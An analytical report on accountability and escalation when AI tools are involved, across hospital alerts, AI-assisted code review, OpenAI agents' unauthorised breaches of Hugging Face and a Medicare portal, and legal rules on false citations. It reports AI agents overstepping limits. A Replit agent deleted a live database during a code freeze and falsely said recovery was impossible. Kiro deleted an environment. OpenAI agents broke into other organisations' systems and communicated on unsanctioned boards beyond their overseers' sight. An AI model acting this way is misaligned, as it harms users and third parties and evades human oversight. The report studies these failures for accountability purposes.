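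Nurses' accounts in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) show what can happen when staff pass on an alert without questioning it. A few years ago, at a hospital in Nevada, a sepsis alert led a charge nurse to tell Adam Hart, another nurse, to start intravenous fluids for an elderly woman. Hart saw that she had a dialysis catheter and warned that her kidneys could not cope with the fluid. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. His objection reached someone with authority over treatment only because a doctor happened to overhear them, and the doctor ordered a drug to raise the woman's blood pressure instead. The hospital declined to comment.

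At a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, a central team monitors patients and sends alerts to the wards. Elven Mitchell, a nurse there, estimates that about half of the alerts are false, yet hospital policy requires bedside staff to assess every one. He says his colleagues have trouble trusting the alerts. Kaiser Permanente says it tests its tools rigorously and leaves decisions to the care teams. These are individual accounts, but they suggest that an intermediary who only relays alerts adds little.

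### How far the comparison goes

| | Duke | Copenhagen |
|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Hours | Minutes |
| First person to see the alert | Rapid response nurse | Call handler |
| Person who decides | Attending physician, after a phone call | The same call handler |
| Reasons given for the alert | The nurse's reading of the chart | None |
| Staff preparation | Nurses helped to design the system and had in-person training | A protocol, with too little training in the researchers' view |
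| Evidence | A project report and 15 interviews | A randomised trial |
| Finding | Doctors said calls got their attention | No significant improvement in recognition |

Duke's nurse looked for supporting evidence, presented the case to the person who had to decide, and checked afterwards that treatment had happened. Nobody in Copenhagen did these things. They plausibly helped, but Duke also involved its staff early and set the alert threshold so that one nurse could handle the alerts, and either could explain why its doctors listened.

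The two studies also produced different kinds of findings. The Copenhagen study measured what handlers did, while the Duke interviews recorded what people thought of the calls. Some of the Copenhagen handlers might have praised the alerts if interviewed, and a randomised trial at Duke might have found no benefit.

Copenhagen also could not simply have copied Duke, because its model was only about 20 seconds ahead of the handlers, and a colleague who stopped to review the alert and then phoned would have used up that lead. An intermediary suits problems that leave time for a conversation. To find out how much the nurse contributes in those cases, a hospital could use the same model throughout and randomly assign each shift to either phone calls or on-screen alerts.

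### What the arrangement asks of the nurse

The calls added work for both nurses and doctors. Nurses had to fit chart reviews and calls around their other patients, and sometimes waited an hour or two to reach a doctor who was busy with an emergency. Some felt uneasy calling about a high-risk patient with so little information, so they waited for more test results. The doctors found the calls disruptive, especially when they learned nothing new. Duke later stopped requiring a call if the doctor had already clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

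The nurses were responsible for raising the alarm and following up, but had no authority over treatment. One told Sandhu and colleagues that urging an attending to start antibiotics "wouldn't go down too well". Another did not argue with doctors who were not worried about sepsis, because they could see the patient and she was looking at a screen. That deference may often be right, but it allows a mistaken doctor to end the escalation with one answer. Neither Duke paper describes a next step for a nurse who still thinks the patient is in danger.

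This could put the nurse in a moral crumple zone. If a patient deteriorates after she has waited for a test result or saved up several patients' names for one call, an investigation could easily focus on her delay and overlook the design that made calling awkward. The papers do not report such a case. Doctors also feared blame. Some asked early on whether a call meant they could be sued if they decided not to treat and the patient developed sepsis.

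Some of the nurses enjoyed the role all the same. They liked the detective work and took pride in a new specialism, and one preferred it to the physical work of the ward. Another suggested recruiting people who wanted the job instead of making it compulsory. Elish and Watkins are concerned that hospitals tend to overlook and undervalue this work. A hospital that budgets for the software but not for the nurse's time may end up with another alert that doctors ignore.

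## Software changes made with AI: who signs them off

At Duke, a nurse looked into each alert before a doctor acted on it. Software companies have a similar step called code review, in which a second engineer reads a change before it goes live. AI strains this step because coding tools can write changes faster than people can read them, and some can also carry out the changes themselves. In March 2026, the press reported that Amazon would make senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes after a series of outages. Amazon denies this. At another company, data show that when AI doubled the number of changes, people reviewed a smaller share of them and commented on fewer of those they did review.

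### The December outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a service interruption affecting Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending. The Financial Times (FT) reported in February 2026 that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

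Several Amazon employees said the company's AI tools had been involved in two recent disruptions, according to Futurism's *Internal Saboteur*, which draws on the FT's reporting. They said the tools had the same permissions as the engineers who ran them. In both cases, the engineers had skipped the usual approval by a second person.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured access role, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 geographic regions and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* also reports Amazon's explanation that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but the employee had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected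 AWS was entirely false.

These accounts of the December incident are compatible. The role gave the tool too much access, and the tool used it to delete the environment. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same damage, but this doesn't show that a person would have chosen to do so. The dispute about a second, earlier incident may also be partly about wording. Gizmodo reports that it did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, so employees could count it as an outage while Amazon denies that it affected AWS.

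The phrase "user error" also puts the fault on the engineer, but Amazon did not say in its statement who misconfigured the role. If someone else did, the engineer is close to being in a moral crumple zone.

### The March meeting and the disputed rule

In early March 2026, some customers could not check out or see prices on Amazon's shopping site and app. Fortune (2026) reports that an outage tracker received more than 22,000 complaints, and that Amazon blamed a software code deployment. Amazon discussed several recent outages at a meeting on 10 March. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note for the meeting, which the FT saw. The note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully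 established".

Under the new rule, junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior engineers to sign off any AI-assisted changes, according to an excerpt from the same article on Briefly, a news aggregator. CNBC also saw an internal document and reported that the reference to AI's role had disappeared before the meeting (Fortune, 2026).

Amazon disputed most of this. It said that none of the incidents had involved AI-written code and that only one had involved an AI tool. In that case, the company said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and the mistake had a wider impact than Amazon's systems should have allowed. Amazon also described the meeting as a routine weekly one and said the FT had corrected some of its initial claims.

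| | Press reports | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| December outage | Kiro deleted and recreated an environment | User error; the AI tool's involvement was a coincidence |
| Earlier outage | Employees say an AI tool was at the centre of one | No second event affected AWS |
| Retail outages | AI-assisted changes contributed to a trend | One incident involved AI advice, and none involved AI-written code |
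| Approval | Juniors need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes | No new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools |

Neither side disputes that Cost Explorer went down in December after an engineer used Kiro with wide permissions, or that bad AI advice played a part in one of the retail incidents. They seem to be talking about different periods. Amazon's count covers outages in a single week, while the trend in the internal documents went back to the third quarter of 2025, according to NDTV, which cites Business Insider. Amazon's count could therefore be correct without disproving the trend.

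The disagreement about approval may have a similar explanation. NDTV reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president at Amazon, told staff that temporary practices would add "controlled friction" to changes in about 335 critical retail systems for 90 days. If these practices included extra approvals and applied whether or not an engineer had used AI to write the code, Amazon could tighten approval and still truthfully deny having a special rule for AI users. After the December outage, it had already announced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

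### What the approver can see

As the FT described it, the rule depends on the author's rank. A senior engineer who signs off a junior's change is responsible for work that an AI tool may have written and the junior may not fully understand. The senior engineer has the authority to reject the change but may not have enough information to judge it.

An approver normally sees the old and new code side by side, the author's description and the results of automated tests, but not what the author asked the AI tool or where its advice came from. In the incident Amazon describes, the advice came from an outdated wiki, and a change based on it might look sensible to anyone who didn't know that. Senior engineers are more likely to know the wiki is outdated, which is a good reason to choose them as approvers. They would also need to know that the change was AI-assisted. An author who took only advice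 from the tool might not think to mention it, and the junior lawyer in Cork v Smith didn't mention using AI.

Approval is harder to apply in a case like the December outage, because an agent acting directly on a live system may leave nothing to read until the damage is done. Peer review for production access might have caught the overly broad role. But to prevent the deletion, the second person would have needed to see what Kiro was about to do in time to stop it.

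Urgent repairs make this worse, because waiting for a signature can prolong an outage. The published sentence on senior sign-off includes no exception for them, and neither does Amazon's description of its peer review. A company can let an engineer act at once and have someone review the change afterwards, but that review can't stop a faulty change from going live. Such an exception might apply often at Amazon, where engineers told the FT that job cuts had left their units with more incidents each day that needed a rapid response.

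The author remains responsible for a change after a second person signs it off, but each may rely on the other's check, as the lawyers did. A company can reduce this risk by stating what each signature means, for example that the author has run the change and the approver has read all of it.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin had already declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. By SaaStr's count, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

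When Lemkin questioned the agent, its replies stated that it had run unauthorised commands and violated an instruction to wait for human approval, according to Fortune (2025). The replies also gave panic as a reason, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what went wrong. The approval rule existed only as an instruction to the agent. Development work and the live app used the same database, and no technical control kept the agent out of it.

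Lemkin discovered the deletion himself (Tom's Hardware). When he asked the agent about restoring the data, it wrongly replied that this was impossible. Replit's documentation already stated that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, covered database changes (The Stack). SaaStr says the agent had no access to that documentation. A rollback did work. Fortune credits Lemkin with recovering the data, while Fast Company, as quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit.

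Like the junior lawyer in Cork v Smith, Lemkin had asked an AI tool about its own mistake. He reached someone with authority by complaining in public. He posted about the deletion on X on 18 July (LatestLY), and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded there two days later. After seeing the post, Masad contacted Lemkin and promised a refund and an investigation (NDTV). Neither Fortune nor SaaStr mentions a support team. A customer with fewer followers might have waited longer, or believed the agent and given up on the data.

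Replit then began separating development databases from live ones automatically. It also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation and started work on a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but thought users still had no way to enforce a code freeze.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while a published app uses a separate one. Replit's recovery page states that users need the support team to recover data that a restored backup has replaced. Separating the databases is a better safeguard than Lemkin's instruction because it works even when the agent ignores what he writes and he isn't watching. But he still has to decide which changes to publish, so some human review remains necessary.

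### When developers' output doubles

The best evidence on approval under pressure comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of an unnamed, medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave engineers twelve months to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review, and merging adds it to the shared code.

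The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The figures on output come from the 564 developers who were active for at least three months.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
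| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per active developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, but AI explains only part of that increase. The researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, and estimate that AI use multiplied output by about 1.5. Some of their alternative methods gave smaller effects, and they are more confident that AI raised output than they are about the size of the increase.

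The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. Some of these got no human review. If the starting percentages hold for early 2025, 11 of every 100 pull requests went without it at the start. For every 100 pull requests then, there were 310 by April 2026, and about 99 of those got no human review. Excluding the unreviewed ones, each reviewer handled roughly 1.6 times as many as before.

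The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The steady number of commented reviews suggests that reviewers had reached a limit, and they probably didn't have time to read everything as closely as before. Some of the approvals without comment may still have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

Reviewers don't seem to have checked AI code less carefully than other code. Compared with the same author's other changes in the same month, and adjusting for size, AI-authored changes were about as likely to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing them. The company kept up mainly by letting more changes skip human review, including through automatic approval.

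By the end of the study, about 90% of the company's pull requests were labelled as AI-authored. At a company like that, a rule like the one the FT described, covering "any AI-assisted changes", would require a senior signature on almost everything junior engineers produce. If the rule applied only to critical systems, senior engineers would have a better chance of reading what they sign. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review, and setting targets for how much people review and how thoroughly.

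### What the steady figures leave open about quality

He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. Even a steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality if approval has become easier to get. The revert rate, the share of changes that undo an earlier one, is a more useful measure, and it fell slightly. Because there were so many more changes, each developer still made about 1.4 times as many reverts.

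Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall. The extra fixes could be repairs to new AI-written code, or to old faults that developers finally had time to fix. In the week after an AI-authored change, developers opened a bug fix in the same part of the codebase 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes, but they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often. This suggests that they were generally busier and that AI code did not need an unusual amount of repair.

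These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. They don't rule out slower damage, because the study did not measure outages, undiscovered faults or how hard the code will be to maintain. A revert also requires someone to notice a fault, which may take longer when fewer people have read the code. The results don't show that human review was unnecessary either. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or human reviewers may never have caught many serious faults. The company was unusually well placed to gain from AI, with no spending limits on the tools and many new codebases, so other companies may do worse.

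### What approvals reveal about trust

Studies of many projects differ on how often people skip review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median project reviewed almost all changes before merging them, whether a person or an AI agent had written them. In projects that did skip reviews, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged without review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. These projects seem to save reviewers' time for riskier changes, much as He and colleagues recommend.

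*On Autopilot?* (2026), by contrast, found that most open-source changes that people made with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The findings may differ partly because *3100 Opinions* calculates a rate for each project first, so that the largest projects do not dominate.

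*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, across 224 organisations, the share of AI-assisted changes that got a human review was typically 8.1 percentage points lower than for other changes. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, so a small number of very productive people may account for most of it. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% among repositories that stayed active throughout.

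An engineer who approves a change made with AI without comment may trust the author or the automated reviewer, or may have run out of time. The activity records used by He and colleagues cannot separate these reasons. The researchers do quote developers in another study who described reviewing AI output as "an endless stream of AI slop", which sounds more like exhaustion than trust. A company could learn more by planting known faults in test changes and asking approvers how much they trust each change. It could then check whether approvers miss more faults in the changes they trust or in those they review at the end of a long queue.

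## When an AI agent harms another organisation: the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents

Jason Lemkin knew that Replit's agent had deleted his database and could complain to the company, but an organisation that wasn't using the agent may not know whose agent harmed it. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into the systems of two other organisations without permission. Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets, disclosed an attack before OpenAI realised that its agents were probably behind it. Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, learned of a breach only when OpenAI emailed it nearly three months later.

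The two incidents show who failed to pass each problem on sooner and how long it took to reach people who could act on it. They are therefore evidence about how problems surface and who is responsible, but they don't measure how far staff trust AI tools.

### Hugging Face raised the alarm first

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents were the likely source, according to the technical report it published in August. One of the report's main takeaways, according to Fortune (2026), is that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

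Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to report the breach publicly. Its disclosure may have prompted OpenAI to examine its own agents, though the order of events doesn't prove it. OpenAI's monitoring did not identify the breach in time for anyone to stop it.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research published a review of the agents' behaviour on 26 August. The review found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 joined the attack. *Agentic AI security*, a blog post by the software vendor Aptible, notes that METR worked from roughly 1,300 of the agents' transcripts rather than the companies' summaries.

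Those transcripts are a detailed record of the agents' activity, but nobody could have read that many messages as they arrived without automated help. METR's review is mainly about how the agents worked together, so it is weaker evidence about who at OpenAI noticed what.

The early accounts were also incomplete. According to Aptible, OpenAI's security and alignment teams later described an attack on internal infrastructure that neither company had mentioned in its first write-up. Aptible also says the whole sequence lasted two months, not four and a half days. If that is right, OpenAI had weeks to notice that something was wrong.

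### OpenAI finds an older breach

On 18 June, an experimental OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal. The files included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

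OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in August, during a review of agent activity that it had begun after the Hugging Face attack in July. The breach had happened more than three weeks before that attack. Without the attack, OpenAI might have had no reason to search its old records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

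| Date in Australia | Who learned of the breach |
|---|---|
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team |
| 11 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity team |
| 14 September | Some of the agency's technology executives |
| 15 September | Australian Signals Directorate, the government's digital intelligence agency |
| 17 September | Senior advisers to the minister for government services |
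| 19 September | Prime minister's office, AI Safety Institute and National Cyber Security Coordinator |

OpenAI's email arrived on 10 September, but nobody at Services Australia noticed it until the next day. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the delay between the breach and the email as 84 days, the figure most often quoted. That count uses the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email, and using Australian dates for both gives 83 days.

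Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI knew about the breach, because its monitoring failed to detect it sooner. At least 29 more passed after it knew, because it decided to wait. Earlier notice would have saved about a month, but only better monitoring could have saved the rest.

### Who at OpenAI knew, and why they waited

OpenAI's security team documented the incident and wrote the email to Services Australia. The public record does not show whom the team told inside the company during the four weeks in between, or who decided to wait. In Cork v Smith, the judge could work out what each of three lawyers knew because he had their messages. The Australian documents provide similar evidence about the government, but not about OpenAI.

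ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more before speaking to those affected. He also called its response "not good enough" and said OpenAI should have told them much sooner (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

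Companies have some reason to check before reporting. The review covered billions of agent runs, and a company that reported every suspicious one would send out many false alarms. Call handlers in Copenhagen had good reason to doubt alerts that were mostly false, and a government security team might likewise come to doubt unverified notices.

But OpenAI did not need a complete account to send a first warning. After opening the email, Services Australia's staff took four days, including a weekend, to confirm that the portal was vulnerable. They could have started in August, while OpenAI continued its investigation. The portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI documented the breach, and an attacker could have found the same weakness.

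Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had learned to inform people "even with partial information". But the first public statements about the breach show that an early notice may need several corrections, which the recipient has to expect. In September, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the agent's dealings with three other government websites as apparently normal. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, some of it non-public.

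### Nine more days inside the government

OpenAI sent its email to a Services Australia inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. A member of the agency's cybersecurity team found it about 36 hours later, during a daily check. In the email, OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" but also stated that one of its models had already used it. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, at first told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". This wording may have made the matter seem less urgent than a report of a break-in would have.

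The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, told the Signals Directorate that afternoon and took the portal offline at 6pm. It rated the incident low impact, which seems reasonable for a system that held statistics. A briefing for the minister, dated 18 September, called the incident sensitive but said it had no regulatory implications. Less than eight weeks later, the government announced it would create an AI safety regulator.

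The briefing rated the harm to the portal, but an agent that works around access restrictions on one website could also do so on a more important one. This risk was a matter for the AI Safety Institute, which did not hear about the incident until 19 September. When an employee of the minister's office asked whether anyone had involved the institute, McDonald replied that the initial effort had gone into "verification, mitigation and hunt". The employee suggested advising the institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

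Like OpenAI, but on a smaller scale, Services Australia chose to establish the facts before telling more people. Its delay was easier to defend because the people who could fix the portal had the information and were using it, whereas in August the people who could fix it had none.

### Why it is harder to warn another organisation

Both victims lacked information that OpenAI had. Hugging Face knew about an attack, but OpenAI held the records that could connect it to its agents. Services Australia had not noticed the breach of the Medicare portal, which OpenAI knew about. Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why government systems had not detected it (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

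An earlier audit, *Management of cyber security incidents*, concluded that Services Australia was not well placed to keep working or recover after a significant cyber incident. This raises concerns about the agency's preparations, but because the finding is about recovery, it does not explain why the agency failed to detect this breach.

A victim may also be unable to tell whose agent did the damage. It can then defend its own systems or go public, but it can't ask the right company to stop the agent. That company may not know its agent is responsible either. OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's disclosure to identify its own agents as the likely source. A company running agents on this scale can't rule itself out by asking its staff, because an agent may attack without any employee ordering it to.

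Inside a company, an engineer who needs approval for a software change usually knows whom to ask. Duke's nurses had a field in the patient record that named the doctor to phone. OpenAI's security team seems to have had no such contact at Services Australia. The public inbox was a normal place to report a weakness in the agency's software, but not an obvious place for a company to admit that its own agent had broken in.

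OpenAI had other ways to reach the government. It had a team in Australia, which the Signals Directorate contacted on 16 September. Marles had also met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to a news aggregator report, Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether Altman or the Australian team knew about the breach at the time. Either the information had not reached the people best placed to pass it on, or they had it and missed an easy opportunity to tell the government.

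Arranging a conversation took time even after the two sides were in touch. On 17 September, the Signals Directorate helped to schedule a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco for 22 September, 12 days after the email in which OpenAI had offered a briefing.

Legal caution could also slow reporting, although there is no direct evidence that it delayed OpenAI's notice. A company that reports its own agent's break-in may be providing evidence against itself. In September, the Australian government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether the breach was a crime. The documents show that the government was somewhat cautious too. On 18 September, McDonald spoke to the agency's chief lawyer about how to approach OpenAI. He also planned to ask the company not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement, which would have kept other organisations from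 learning about it in the meantime. Albanese announced the breach six days later.

The federal police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime, Head Topics reports. Everyone involved in the response may have assumed that making a report was someone else's job, or officials may have decided against making one.

### When disclosure is voluntary

The AI researcher Toby Walsh warned after the Hugging Face attack that "we're relying on the goodwill of OpenAI to tell us what's happening" (SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'*). In October, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify the government, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

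A third case shows how a company can use that discretion. OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board. On 5 September, Reuters journalist Satter wrote that OpenAI officials had learned of this weeks earlier and kept it quiet. OpenAI confirmed it after Reuters published the story. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of the US Congress had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said OpenAI had refused to answer (Fortune, 2026).

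OpenAI reported the Medicare breach before any journalist exposed it, although it could probably have kept the breach secret. The government's anger at how OpenAI reported it is understandable, but companies will watch how governments treat those that come forward. A lawyer who finds a false citation similarly has to guess what will happen if they admit it.

### What OpenAI and Australia have promised

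OpenAI apologised to Australians on 29 September and again at the hearing a week later. Kwon promised to use "all the right channels" so that several parts of a government would hear about an incident. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Kwon also described new internal measures to address rogue agents.

OpenAI was still searching for past incidents in October. It said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search and using AI models to review about 50 petabytes of data. By the hearing, the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. With that many organisations to notify, it can't rely on finding a suitable email address each time.

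OpenAI had also set itself deadlines for public disclosure, according to press reports that an Australian official cited on 18 September. It would report incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Counted from 12 August, the longer deadline would have fallen on 28 August, almost two weeks before the email. But OpenAI decides when an incident is ready, so the deadline may do little to prevent the kind of delay Kwon apologised for. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that his company would notify the Australian authorities within days.

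On 10 November, the Australian government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident and accepted all of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that quotes several of them, one recommendation is for the government to "consider" mandatory reporting within a set time. Another is to explore protections for developers and others who promptly report incidents and near misses. The review also raises the possibility of a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

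EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no reporting duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. It has also promised national AI standards by the end of 2026 that would specify how companies must notify the government, according to Head Topics. The effect of a reporting deadline will depend largely on when the reporting period begins. If it began when a company discovered an incident, a short deadline could have removed most of the 29 days that OpenAI waited after discovery, but none of the 54 days before it. Starting the period at discovery could also discourage companies from looking for incidents, unless the rules also required monitoring.

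The protection for people who report promptly is probably as important as the deadline. Without it, a security team that finds a breach has to weigh the victim's need for a warning against the risk of exposing its employer to prosecution. But if the protection is too broad, a company could escape the consequences of poor monitoring just by reporting its failures on time.

The review's findings remain unpublished, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons. Marles said the report shows that Australia has "really good cybersecurity protections in place right now" (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)). But Services Australia learned about the breach from the company responsible, which is hard to reconcile with his claim, and outsiders cannot check the claim without the report.

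## Rules that name who is responsible and whom to tell

Australia is still writing its rules on reporting AI incidents. Three other regimes already cover some of the same issues: the regulation of solicitors in England and Wales, the European Union's AI Act, and the Senior Managers Regime for British banks and insurers. They differ on who is responsible, what authority and support that person must have, whom a worker should tell about a problem, and how fast.

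The Senior Managers Regime ties responsibility to authority most closely, but only for executives. The AI Act will require employers to give authority to the people who oversee high-risk systems, but not before December 2027. The solicitors' rules are the most specific about whom an ordinary worker can tell.

### What the Ayinde judgment asks of firm leaders

The High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) deals with two cases in which lawyers put false citations before a court. In the first, a homelessness claim, the pupil barrister Sarah Forey cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI to prepare the claim. The judges thought that either she had included fake cases deliberately, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue.

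Haringey Law Centre, a charity, had instructed Forey. When the council's solicitor could not find the five cases, Sunnelah Hussain, a paralegal at the centre, asked Forey for copies that day and again the next. Two weeks later, the council wrote that the cases did not exist, and Hussain forwarded the letter at once. Forey eventually drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". She asked whether Hussain or Hussain's supervisor, the solicitor Victor Amadigwe, could review it. Amadigwe told Hussain to send it after changing "I" and "me" to "we".

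The court completely cleared Hussain, the paralegal, because she had referred everything to Amadigwe or Forey and had followed Amadigwe's instructions. An earlier judge could not have known this, because Hussain appeared to have written the reply herself, but the centre's internal emails and call notes showed otherwise. The court referred Amadigwe to the SRA because the council's letter had put him on notice and he had done too little about it. Because Hussain had passed her doubt upward in writing, responsibility for what happened next fell on her supervisor rather than on her.

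In the second case, a solicitor relied on legal research that his client had done with AI. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One false authority carried the name of the judge dealing with the application. A firm's rules on how its own staff use AI would not have covered this research, just as K&L Gates's block on AI tools did not cover an outline from another firm.

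The judges also called for "practical and effective measures" from people with leadership responsibilities, such as managing partners and the heads of barristers' chambers. Those measures must ensure that every lawyer understands and follows their duties when using AI. In future cases of this kind, the court may ask whether leaders have done this. The judges listed several sets of existing guidance and concluded that guidance alone was not enough.

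Managing partners are a sensible choice because they can change how a firm checks its work and how much time it allows for checking. But the judgment does not specify what measures would be enough. A managing partner might reasonably believe that introducing compulsory training meets the court's demand, although Sullivan & Cromwell had such training and still filed false citations.

### What supervisors of solicitors must be able to do

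The SRA updated its guidance on supervision in June 2026, after the Court of Appeal ruled that unqualified staff may carry out litigation tasks on a solicitor's behalf. The solicitor remains responsible for those tasks. The expanded guidance explains how solicitors can show that they are directing and controlling the work (SRA, 2026). It creates no new rules, but the SRA will consider it when enforcing existing ones.

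Under the SRA's *Effective supervision*, before accepting the role, supervisors should consider whether they have the expertise to understand the work and can actually control it. Firms should consider how many people each supervisor looks after and what other work the supervisor has. Staff must know who supervises them, and firms should check that supervision works in practice.

The guidance includes fictional examples. In one, a solicitor with their own caseload supervises ten paralegals and looks at their work only every few months, which the SRA would not consider effective supervision. In another, six paralegals advise clients from a template that nobody has updated since the lease terms changed. Their supervising partner looks at their work only when one of them asks for help, so the fault goes unnoticed for more than five years. The SRA therefore recommends that supervisors who check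 only a sample include work that staff have not asked them to look at. The lesson also applies to AI, since a junior who trusts a false answer has no reason to ask for help.

The guidance tells staff to raise issues well before a deadline and to say when something is urgent. It also passes on suggestions from firms, such as clarifying which matters need escalation and listing the documents that staff must always discuss in draft. However, it sets no time limit for supervisors to respond, so a junior who raises a doubt an hour before filing may still have to decide alone.

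The guidance has only two short paragraphs on AI, which require appropriate human review of AI-assisted work and a qualified person to keep ultimate responsibility for it. The firms suggest that a partner or senior solicitor should sign off every court document. In Cork v Smith, a partner and a senior associate both approved the first letter, so such a rule would not have been enough. It matters more that, under the guidance, a check should cover whether the legal work is accurate.

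In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), where "UK" stands for an anonymous appellant, the Upper Tribunal thought that a supervisor who lets a junior's false citations through is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check their own work. Such a supervisor also fails to help the junior develop. The tribunal has changed its claim form so that the lawyer who signs must confirm that every authority exists, can be found from its citation and supports the point made. The signature therefore confirms a specific check rather than responsibility in general.

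The SRA's warning notice on AI followed in August. It explains that AI has no legal personality, so solicitors remain accountable however they prepared the work, and that relying on AI output would not be a suitable defence for filing false citations. It also restates the rule that managers who run a firm together are jointly responsible for its compliance, and each can be held responsible for all of it. Like the supervision guidance, the notice adds no new duties, but a solicitor who doesn't take proper account of it risks disciplinary action.

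### The compliance officer as an internal contact

A solicitor who doubts a supervisor's work can also go to the firm's compliance officer for legal practice. Under the SRA's draft authorisation rules, a firm must have one at all times, with some exceptions. The officer must be a qualified lawyer who works for or manages the firm and agrees to take the role. The SRA must also approve them. The officer must take all reasonable steps to make sure the firm follows the rules.

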